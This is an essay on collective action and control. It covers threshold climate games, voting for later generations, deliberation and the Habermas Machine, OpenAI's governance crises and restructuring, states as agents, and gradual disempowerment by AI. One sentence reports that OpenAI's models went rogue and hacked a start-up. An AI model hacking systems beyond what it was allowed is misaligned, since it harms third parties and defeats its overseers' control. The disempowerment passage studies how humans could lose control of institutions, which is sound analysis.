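Suppose ten people will each lose £30 unless they jointly buy enough units of protection, at £1 a unit. If they know they need exactly 100 units, they can buy ten each. Nobody gains by buying only nine, because saving £1 would mean losing £30. Now suppose the number needed is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Within that range, each extra unit cuts the risk by one percentage point. That is worth £3 to the group but only 30p to the buyer, who paid £1 for it. Selfish players will buy nothing, although they would all be better off if each bought fifteen units and removed the risk entirely.

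Laboratory groups behave much as this reasoning predicts. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes the experiments as showing that groups can coordinate when they know the threshold, but that when they don't, coordination collapses and catastrophe is "all but guaranteed". Groups still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Uncertainty about how bad the damage would be does not have the same destructive effect.

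*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did worst when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was, though it helped if members signalled early that they were willing to share the burden fairly. But knowing the threshold is not always enough. Milinski's groups also knew theirs, and many failed even at the highest risk.

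Cooperation also depends on how uncertain the threshold is. If the ten people knew that it lay between 90 and 110, each unit bought within that range would cut the risk by five percentage points. That would be worth £1.50 to the buyer, so even a selfish player would have reason to pay if the others did. In this example, that reason disappears once the range is wider than thirty units. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind, and in their laboratory test people's behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it. Measuring a danger more precisely might therefore enable a group to cooperate even if its members' preferences stay the same.

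### Voting on behalf of later generations

In a game that Hauser, Rand and colleagues introduced in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), a group's restraint benefits only strangers who play later, whereas a group that avoids a climate disaster benefits itself. Five people, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow.

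The researchers recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid 50 cents for taking part and up to a dollar more depending on the game, which made each unit worth about five cents. They left out roughly half the recruits, who had failed tests on the rules. Then they started twenty pools under each of these three rules:

| Rule | What each person takes | What happened |
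|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Whatever they like, up to 20 | Of 18 pools that went on to a second generation, 4 were still full; by the fourth generation none were |
| Binding vote | The median (middle) of the five proposals | All 20 pools lasted until the game ended |
| Partly binding vote | Three people take the median of their own proposals; two take what they like | Far fewer pools survived than under the binding vote |

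Most people behaved well even under free choice, where 68 per cent took ten units or fewer. But one greedy player can exhaust a pool that four others are trying to save. If 68 per cent of people hold back, the chance that five people picked at random will all do so is about 15 per cent. The chance that at least three will, which is all a vote needs, is about 81 per cent. (These figures are rough, because a player who takes slightly too much can be offset by one who takes less.)

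The vote also changed how people behaved. Nobody had to fear being the only one to make a sacrifice, and the share who held back rose to 88 per cent. At that rate, a majority in a group of five will hold back almost 99 times in a hundred.

With an ordinary shared resource, a binding vote can work even among selfish people, because everyone gains if everyone holds back. In this experiment, though, a selfish voter would propose taking all 20 units. The vote stopped a minority from defeating the people who cared about later generations, but it did not make others care. It remained largely effective when restraint meant giving up more units. Each cut of ten units in the safe total lowered a pool's chance of surviving a generation by about fifteen percentage points.

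The partly binding vote failed because voters can do little to make up for what the others take. If the two free players take 20 units each, the three voters can save the pool only by taking three each. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by randomly sampling their participants' real decisions. After fifteen generations, 84 per cent of pools survived under the full vote and 1.5 per cent under the partial one. Survival falls to about 1.5 per cent after fifteen generations if about three pools in four survive each one, so a rule that usually works for one generation can still fail to preserve a resource over many. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which put binding limits on the emissions of only some countries.

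If people's attitudes stayed the same, the advantage of voting would grow with the size of the group. Imagine a million people, of whom 68 per cent want to take 10 units each and 32 per cent want to take 20. Under free choice they would take an average of 13.2 units each and exhaust the pool, but a vote would always save it. A group of five choosing freely sometimes saves the pool because few of its members happen to want 20 units, but a million people are too many for that to happen by chance.

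The experimenters also made the question easy to vote on. Everyone under the binding vote had to take the same amount, so each proposal was a single number and the median could decide the outcome. If the players had voted on how much each person should take, they would have faced the problem of dividing a dollar, in which some majority always prefers a different division to the one proposed.

Hauser and colleagues also compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after controlling for income, inequality, corruption and other differences. This fits the experimental result but is much weaker evidence about voting, because democracies differ from other states in so many ways.

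### Whether discussion brings people into line

Voting would be easier if discussion could turn a complicated question into a choice along a single dimension. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion has this effect, using data from Deliberative Polls. The organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups led by trained moderators, question experts who disagree, and give their views again at the end.

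List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a common line. With three options and no ties, this share cannot fall below two thirds. The three climate blocs are exactly at that minimum, since any two of them fit a line that the third does not. In the Deliberative Polls, the share tended to rise over the weekend, and it rose more on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have learned more. Participants did not generally come to agree more about what to do.

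Their illustration is a choice between coal, gas and wind power. People may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is somewhere in between, although prices have changed since. Someone who cares most about the environment will then rank wind first and coal last, someone who cares most about cost will rank coal first and wind last, and nobody has a reason to put gas last. People could also get such rankings by copying politicians they trust. The link with learning suggests that copying is not the whole explanation, but people who learn a lot in a weekend may differ from the rest in other ways.

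An experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, provides a better test. According to *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), half the participants discussed how local towns should share revenue and then whether to expand the airport, while the other half took the issues in the opposite order. Researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not reached it yet. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part.

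Ingham criticises this experiment because there was no cycle for discussion to remove. The energy example shows why a test that began with a cycle would be harder. A country decides how much of its power to get from each of three fuels, and three shares that add up to 100 per cent can vary in two dimensions. Even if people agreed completely about what each fuel is like, discussion would solve the problem only if it also led them to judge all the mixes on one scale.

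Discussion could also make matters worse. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports computer simulations in which discussion among people strongly biased towards their own opinions tended to create irrational group preferences. Diplomats instructed to defend a national position may resemble those simulated people more than they resemble volunteers at a weekend of moderated discussion.

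### A machine that drafts common ground

Weekend meetings are expensive and include a few hundred people at most. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper method, tested on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. The "Habermas Machine", built mainly at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works with groups of about five. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects drafts through a simulated election. The members then rank the selected drafts, criticise the winner in private and rank revised versions.

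In 75 groups, one member also acted as mediator and could earn a bonus by writing a statement that the others preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over people who had some training but were not professionals.

Groups were less divided after using the machine. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions became no more united. Members converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that people respond to mediation whether or not a machine does it.

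The statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms. Members still moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks and considered nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses and the machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group could produce a well-written statement that repeats its errors.

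A statement that most members endorse could be the start of what Pettit calls a voice. But the machine takes each question separately, so a group could endorse a costly climate target one week and reject every way of paying for it the next. An AI system could probably be made to point out such conflicts, but the members would still have to decide which statement to give up.

A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, considers whether such systems could make it easier to include very many people, give them equal influence and have them think carefully, all at once. James Fishkin, who developed the Deliberative Poll, described how hard it is to do all three. The essay warns that a language model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. These people would then have less influence over which drafts the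 group sees, and worldwide they would be the great majority.

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the experimental results but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who communicate only through a mediator miss the chance to get to know one another. This loss may matter most afterwards, when members have to trust one another to do what the statement says.

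It is also unclear how the method would work for a whole population. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five and estimated that a language model available in 2024 could take in a thousand opinions at once. At the average length of 65 words, eight billion opinions would come to 520 billion words. A system could combine the statements of small groups into statements for larger ones, in stages, but this can distort the result. If 25 people divide into five groups of five, a view held by nine of them can have a majority in three of the groups.

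### Rules that the players could not break

Players in the threshold games contributed voluntarily, so their successes show that people can sometimes cooperate without being forced to. The experimenters enforced only the penalty for failure. A real danger would cause harm without anyone enforcing a penalty, but people outside a laboratory can doubt that the danger exists.

The binding vote succeeded only because the experimenters enforced it by giving every player exactly the median amount. The partly binding vote, which exempted only two players in five, was much less successful. The experimenters also imposed the rule, so the players never had to agree to it. A real population would have to adopt such a rule, and the people who want to take the most would have the strongest reason to stay out.

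The findings about discussion depend much less on force. Moderators kept the Deliberative Polls balanced, but nobody had to change their mind. People who endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements didn't have to act on them or pay for anything, and the same people might agree much less readily if they had to pay.

The experiments were also short. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the sessions, so their results do not show whether the agreement lasted. In Hauser's game, a player who held back gave up about 50 cents for strangers who might be online soon afterwards. People may give up more for their own grandchildren, but they can also tell themselves that their grandchildren will be richer or will invent a remedy.

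Unlike every lasting company and state, these groups did not have to create their own decision procedures and then get their members to obey them.

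## Companies and states as holders of control

Many companies and states have kept their decision procedures working for generations, but control can still be missing in two ways. An organisation may fail to achieve its goals, as an army does when it keeps losing battles, or it may achieve them while no person can change them. Chin and colleagues call whatever sets goals an "entity", and whatever an entity uses to achieve them a "system". A company can be both, since it sets its own goals and its owners use it to achieve theirs. If nobody could change its goals, the company would still be an entity, perhaps a very effective one, but it would no longer be anyone's system.

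### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive

The founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried to settle in advance who would control the organization. In 2015 they set it up as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Research soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what its investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to the investors.

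On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned the same day. Fortune (2024) recounts that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, openly backed Altman. Microsoft then announced that it had hired both men to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

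Even people who had helped bring about the dismissal signed the letter. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's account of Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, chief technology officer Mira Murati, who had reported problems with Altman's management to the board, signed first. Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". So nobody legally overruled the board, but it could not make its decision last a week, and three of the four directors lost their seats in the attempt. The board therefore did not control who ran OpenAI, although its rules gave it that power.

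Microsoft and the staff had more influence, although neither had a vote. Microsoft's offer would have been worth much less if only Altman and Brockman had accepted it, and the staff could threaten to leave together because they could go to Microsoft. Many of them also had a financial stake in the company, which a collapse would have wiped out. They had no union or procedure for making decisions, but the letter partly substituted for one by collecting their conditional promises to leave and showing each person how many others had signed. Still, they showed only that they could reverse one decision that nearly all of them opposed. Nothing in the episode suggests that they could have set OpenAI's safety policy or settled a question that divided them.

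It is harder to say whether the company itself was in control. It had three chief executives in five days, two of them temporary, and for a while outsiders could not tell who could make commitments on its behalf. It had briefly lost what Pettit calls a voice. Its decision structure remained formally in place, since the board that dismissed Altman also agreed to his return, and on French's account both decisions were the company's own. But such a structure works only while the people in it keep doing their jobs.

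According to the review, the directors acted in haste, did not warn key stakeholders and did not hold a full inquiry. A board with better preparation and a stronger case might have won, but it would still have depended on staff who could leave and on an investor ready to hire them.

### The restructuring of 2025

Within a year, OpenAI's management was planning to end the nonprofit's control. The plan became public in September 2024, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the proposal OpenAI published that December, a company would run the business and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on areas such as health care and education. But OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to stop the plan.

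On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a different restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that the state would not object to the restructuring and would receive advance notice of significant changes in governance (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

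OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result of its restructuring "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which criticized the original plan, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. It judges the outcome substantially better than the December proposal but weaker in important ways than the previous structure. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, and the nonprofit lost its exclusive right to govern AGI if OpenAI develops it.

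Two elected state officials stopped management from getting what it first asked for. The Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the officials who can enforce that mission answer to the voters of two states. Those states have about 0.5% of the world's population, and the mission's other beneficiaries have no way to complain.

### Who can stop OpenAI now

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains most of the terms now in force. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), in practice an internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether it is safe enough to release.

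| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's board | Appoint all the company's directors and remove any of them | Nine of its eleven members are also company directors |
| Foundation's safety committee | Halt a release, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds | It relies on the company for information |
| Shareholders | Remove company directors by a two-thirds vote | At most a third of the board in twelve months, and they cannot appoint replacements |
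| Chief executive | Decide whether a model is safe to release | The committee can halt the release and the board can dismiss him |
| Attorneys general | Go to court if the Foundation neglects its mission | They do not run the company |
| Staff | Nothing formal | They can leave, as they threatened to in 2023 |

The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's power over the company is therefore largely those nine people's power over themselves. If the company went astray, they would have to decide, as directors of the Foundation, whether to dismiss themselves from the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. They may consider those interests on other matters, such as lobbying. The memorandum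 requires the directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training in their different duties.

The Foundation also has a great deal of money at stake. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the value of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025, a year in which it made about $41 million in grants. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead it to favour speed over caution.

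According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former staff held the remaining 47 per cent. If votes are proportional to shares, shareholders could not reach the two thirds needed to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes without Microsoft, and even with Microsoft they would need more than four fifths of the remaining shares. The shareholders' power to remove directors is therefore hard to use, and Microsoft's consent matters more than anyone else's.

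The safety committee can halt only what it knows about. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, Murati said under oath that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no". This is one person's account, from a lawsuit brought against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival company. A judge dismissed the suit after the jury found that Musk had filed it too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), so the result does not show whether she was right. But a committee whose members work elsewhere would have trouble finding out if something like this happened.

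Investor pressure will probably grow. OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and brought the heads of two banks onto its boards the next month (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Its competitor Anthropic listed its shares that November with a different safeguard. A trust, designed to have five members with no financial interest in the company, appoints four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule that gives the board the decision on whether to release a dangerous model. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board-level safety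 committee.

Good governance would not give OpenAI control over everything that matters to its mission. In July 2026 it disclosed that its own models had gone rogue and hacked a start-up. And if it halted a model, a competitor could release a similar one a month later. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. But this commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so, as Not For Private Gain notes, it is not legally binding.

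### How a state outlives its governments

In October 2010 Germany made the last payment on bonds it had issued between the world wars to finance reparations. By then the country had been through dictatorship, defeat in war, division and reunification, and the politicians who had agreed to the loans were long dead. Germany's creditors and its own government still treated it as the borrower.

Alexander Wendt, in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), attributes such continuity to knowledge shared by the people in a state. New officials learn what the state has promised, whom it regards as an enemy and who may give orders, and they act on what they learn. The state's aims can therefore outlast any particular group of officials. Wendt concludes that states are real agents, because someone who knew only about the individuals could not explain why successive governments behave so similarly.

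In *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001), Toni Erskine says that to be a moral agent, a group needs an identity that does not depend on having particular members, an identity over time, a decision-making structure and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states easily meet these conditions. But Erskine also discusses "quasi-states", which have legal sovereignty but very little capacity to exercise it. A government that cannot collect taxes or police its own territory may control almost nothing, even if it signs the same treaties as its neighbours.

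Sean Fleming doubts that a state has to be an agent. In *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), he follows Hobbes, who held that a state is a person only because somebody represents it. Hobbes pointed out that an overseer can represent even a bridge, which can then own the money for its repairs. A state likewise owes what its authorised representatives borrow, and it remains the same state as long as one representative succeeds another.

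On Wendt's view, a state could keep pursuing an aim that none of its present members would choose, so voters who replace a government may change less than they expect. Fleming's view implies that whatever the state does can be traced to particular representatives, and one can ask who authorised them and who can remove them. Both views can explain why a promise in the proposed Manchester Compact would still bind Britain after Burnham left office.

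A state that lasts may still change its aims. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. It was the same state throughout, with the same debts and constitution. But a state cannot achieve an aim that takes fifty years if it reverses that aim every four.

### A state overrules a company

A state with enough capacity can stop a company quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. In the same month, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but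 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result amounts to one.

For those nineteen days, neither Anthropic's founders nor its directors had the final say over what it sold. This is good evidence that the American state can control a company within its borders when it wants to, but weaker evidence that it can direct how the technology develops. Making a company withdraw a product is much easier than getting companies to build the right one, and the same order would have had far less force against a company in another country.

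It also leaves open which people were in control. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal. Officials appointed by an elected President used export-control powers that earlier Congresses had granted. Americans who disliked the withdrawal could vote against the President's party in November, but they had to weigh it against everything else they liked or disliked about the party. People in other countries who used the models could not vote.

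### Whether citizens steer the state

The best-known attempt to measure how far citizens steer a government is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured some change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated the views of people at the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"). They also recorded which side 43 powerful interest groups had taken.

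The table shows how much the predicted chance of a change rose, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest levels of support from each group.

| Whose support | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 64 | 3 |
| Economic elites | 81 | 76 |
| Interest groups | 59 | 56 |

Gilens and Page found that the apparent influence of average citizens on American policy almost disappears once one accounts for what the affluent want. Newspapers reported this as showing that America was an oligarchy. Gilens and Page also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time.

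Much of the criticism concerns how often the two income groups agree. If middle-income and affluent people nearly always want the same thing, a regression has little information with which to separate their influence on government, and small errors in measuring opinion can shift most of the estimated influence to one group. Omar Bashir used simulated data in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) to show that the method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent.

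The near tie shows that the affluent did not win every dispute, but it cannot show that the middle had an equal share of control. If a die decided every disputed proposal, passing one in three, and each group favoured half of these proposals and opposed the other half, each group would get its way half the time without having any influence. Most of its wins would be proposals it opposed that failed.

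Peter Enns (2015) argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that average citizens would often get similar policies even if politicians listened only to the rich, because the two groups' opinions are so close. Gilens answered that this would be democracy by coincidence. He is right about control, because if politicians listened only to the rich, average citizens would lose the policies they want whenever the rich wanted something else. Citizens might have control on standby, in Pettit's sense, if politicians knew that voters would punish them for departing from what voters want. It is hard to tell that apart from coincidence using these data, because policy matches citizens' opinions in both cases.

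Later studies have looked beyond the US federal government. *Not Just Money* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, 2021) found that German policy between 1980 and 2013 followed the preferences of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer ones, even though private money matters much less in German campaigns than in American ones. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compared many countries and found a slight advantage for the rich. *Dynamic Democracy* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2022) followed the American states over more than eighty years. Policy barely responded to opinion in any one year, but the small changes added up, and over decades a state's policies came much closer to what its residents wanted.

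This work suggests that the headline claim of oligarchy is exaggerated, and that the textbook picture of majority rule is even less accurate. Citizens in established democracies seem to move policy in the direction they want, but slowly and with unequal influence. Slow control may be good enough for pensions or schools, where voters can correct a mistake ten years later, but it is much less suited to a technology that changes every few months.

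### Group agents and AI systems

A company that nobody can redirect has something in common with a machine in the same position. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and suggests that group agents are a special case of AI. They are artificial systems with goals and beliefs, and they run on people and procedures instead of electronics. Like a robot, a company takes in information from many sources, combines it, revises its view and acts. List accepts one large difference, which is that a group can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system may need no human participation once it is running.

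Organisations and AI systems can both cause harm for which no individual seems responsible enough, as the operator of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* did. List proposes that society let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible, which means that they can make moral judgements, have the information to make them well and have control over what they do. He proposes that society allow autonomous AI systems on the same terms, or else require some person or company to accept full liability for them.

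In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva objects both to banning autonomous systems and to making somebody liable for everything they do. A medical system might diagnose patients better than doctors without being able to reason about morality, and people would die if it were banned. Making somebody liable for everything it does would be unfair, since the problem arose only because nobody was fully responsible. An insurance scheme could compensate patients without blaming anyone, and regulators could take a bad system off the market. A company has a board that controls it, and some of the company's members have agreed to answer for it, but a learning system that changes after its makers have sold it may have nobody in that position.

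The point about insurance is convincing for medicine, where regulators can count the errors and hospitals can switch to another product. It is less convincing for military systems, where a single error may start a war. The contrast with boards is also weaker than it seems. OpenAI's directors had all the formal control over their company that Da Silva has in mind, and it failed the first time they used it against the chief executive. The people who are supposed to answer for companies and AI systems may lose control of both.

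David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that the handover of control to artificial agents, which people now worry about, happened centuries ago with the creation of modern states and corporations. Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, a kind of automaton with human parts. Such machines can borrow money over generations, wage war on a scale that no individual could and keep a promise after everyone who made it has died. They helped people become much richer and live much longer, but they also brought industrial war and a warming climate. Runciman thinks the important question now is how these older artificial agents will combine with the new ones.

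If Runciman is right, humans gave up control to states and companies a few hundred years ago, so it is too late to call for humans to "retain" it. But unlike the parts of a machine, the people inside an institution can refuse to do what it requires. This has often mattered, and institutions have to allow for it. On the night of 9 November 1989, the officer in charge of a Berlin border crossing faced a growing crowd without clear orders and opened the gate. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they refused to work for the board. Replacing people with electronic parts might remove this check. A 2025 workshop at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, addressed whether AI systems could themselves be members of group agents, and how that would affect a group's obligations.

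### If institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling. People steer institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and buying, but institutions also serve people because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly cooperates, and a company needs workers and customers. This dependence limits how badly an institution can treat people, even where they have no vote.

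If AI could do nearly all of the work more cheaply than people, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. The state would draw its revenue from AI companies rather than from wages, and machines could staff its offices and its army. People might keep the vote, but the state would have less to lose by ignoring them, and the companies that fund it would have more influence over the laws. These losses would reinforce one another, because people with less economic power would have less political power to regain it. Chin and colleagues describe the danger as people ending up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They add that people can lose control without AI gaining it.

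In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave. The letter succeeded because the company could not have carried on without them. If AI systems could have taken over their work immediately, the board could have let them leave.

States funded by oil are the closest historical test, since they can pay for themselves without taxing their people much. Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped authoritarian governments survive, particularly since the 1970s. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals had made them less democratic. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and remains one. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, so even if Ross is right, their history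 does not test the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Critics can also point out that institutions already look after many people whose labour they do not need. Rich countries, for example, spend a large share of their budgets on pensioners. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and their children and grandchildren work, so this spending may show only that a population with bargaining power protects its own. No state has yet been able to replace all of its population's work.

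A stronger objection is that even if AI does all the work, people will own the AI and have a say over what it does. Workers could become shareholders, directly or through the state, and live well without bargaining power as workers. This depends on how ownership is distributed and whether the state keeps enforcing their claims. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of one of the most valuable AI companies on behalf of all humanity, but humanity does not appoint its directors.

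The most hopeful reply is that AI could strengthen the people whom institutions might otherwise ignore. A citizen with a loyal and capable AI assistant could read every budget, notice every broken promise and organise with others with almost no effort. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies and governments will have more powerful assistants, and that a company which held back out of concern for the public would fall behind its rivals. The players in Milinski's climate game face the same problem. A binding rule could solve it, and people are in the best position to insist on one while companies and governments still need their work.

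## Whether the world's population could decide as one body

No single state can bind every company and government on Earth, so a rule binding all of them would have to come from a wider body. The world's people are not such a body now, but they might be able to become one. List and Koenig-Archibugi, who devised the example of the three climate policies, propose a way to test whether humanity could be a demos, the "people" in "rule by the people".

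They define a demos as a set of people who meet the right test of membership and who could, with democratic institutions, function as a group agent like a state. The institutions need not exist, or even be likely to, as long as nothing about the people themselves would stop such institutions from working. The population of a settled democracy easily qualifies. Yugoslavia's did not as the country broke up, and Iraq's did not, at least for a time, after the invasion of 2003. Commentators disagree about Europe's, but it is surely closer to qualifying than it was a century ago.

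A demos is therefore defined by an ability, which people can have without using, as Collins says of unorganised groups. List and Koenig-Archibugi say a population has this ability if it would function as a state-like agent in some circumstances that people could feasibly reach from the present.

### Who would belong

The first question is who belongs, which is partly a moral question. A vote cannot settle it, because people would already have to know who was entitled to vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* describes two common answers. Either everyone subject to a rule should have a say in it, or everyone it significantly affects should. People in a country outside the World Trade Organization don't have to follow its rules but are still affected by the tariffs it regulates, so they get a say only under the second answer.

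Valentini argues in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* that even the narrower answer sometimes includes the whole world, because border controls restrict everyone's freedom to move and international property law helps determine who owns what. David Miller objects that a border only prevents people from doing something, whereas coercion forces them to do a particular thing. Valentini replies that tax law could also be said to prevent people from keeping their income, and nobody thinks this exempts it from democratic control.

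If what counts is how decisions affect people, their stakes will usually be unequal. Rising seas threaten someone in the Maldives far more than someone in Britain. Thomas Christiano takes this as a reason against worldwide democracy, because an equal vote would be unfair when stakes differ so much. Valentini would instead give people a say in proportion to their stakes. She accepts that people will disagree about how large the stakes are, but thinks some comparisons are beyond reasonable dispute. Such comparisons may show that Bangladesh should count for more than Britain on flooding, but not how much more, and the exact weights could decide a close vote.

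Will Kymlicka starts from identity and holds that people share a fate "if they care about each other's fate", whatever outside forces act on them. Robert Goodin answers that whom we feel attached to is morally arbitrary, and that such attachments matter only because they tie people's interests together.

When a decision affects far more people than feel they belong together, governments can try to widen the sense of belonging or reduce the effects that cross borders, but neither always works. For example, a country can import less food but cannot keep out other countries' carbon dioxide. List and Koenig-Archibugi think humanity is at least a candidate for deciding as one body on worldwide issues, because those issues affect everyone. They focus mostly on whether it could function as one.

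### Coherence and cohesion

They require a population to have external coherence and internal cohesion. A population is externally coherent if an observer could ascribe consistent preferences to it as a whole, using some democratic standard such as majority rule. It is internally cohesive if its members agree enough to accept collective decisions and carry them out.

A population can be cohesive even if its members want different things. List and Koenig-Archibugi distinguish substantive agreement, in which people hold the same view, from meta-agreement, in which they agree on what the issue is about. Two voters who want tax rates of 20 and 50 per cent disagree in substance, but if both see the choice as a scale from low tax to high, each can recognise 35 per cent as a compromise. List and Koenig-Archibugi tentatively suggest that a demos needs meta-agreement on most issues and substantive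 agreement only on fundamental ones, such as its constitution.

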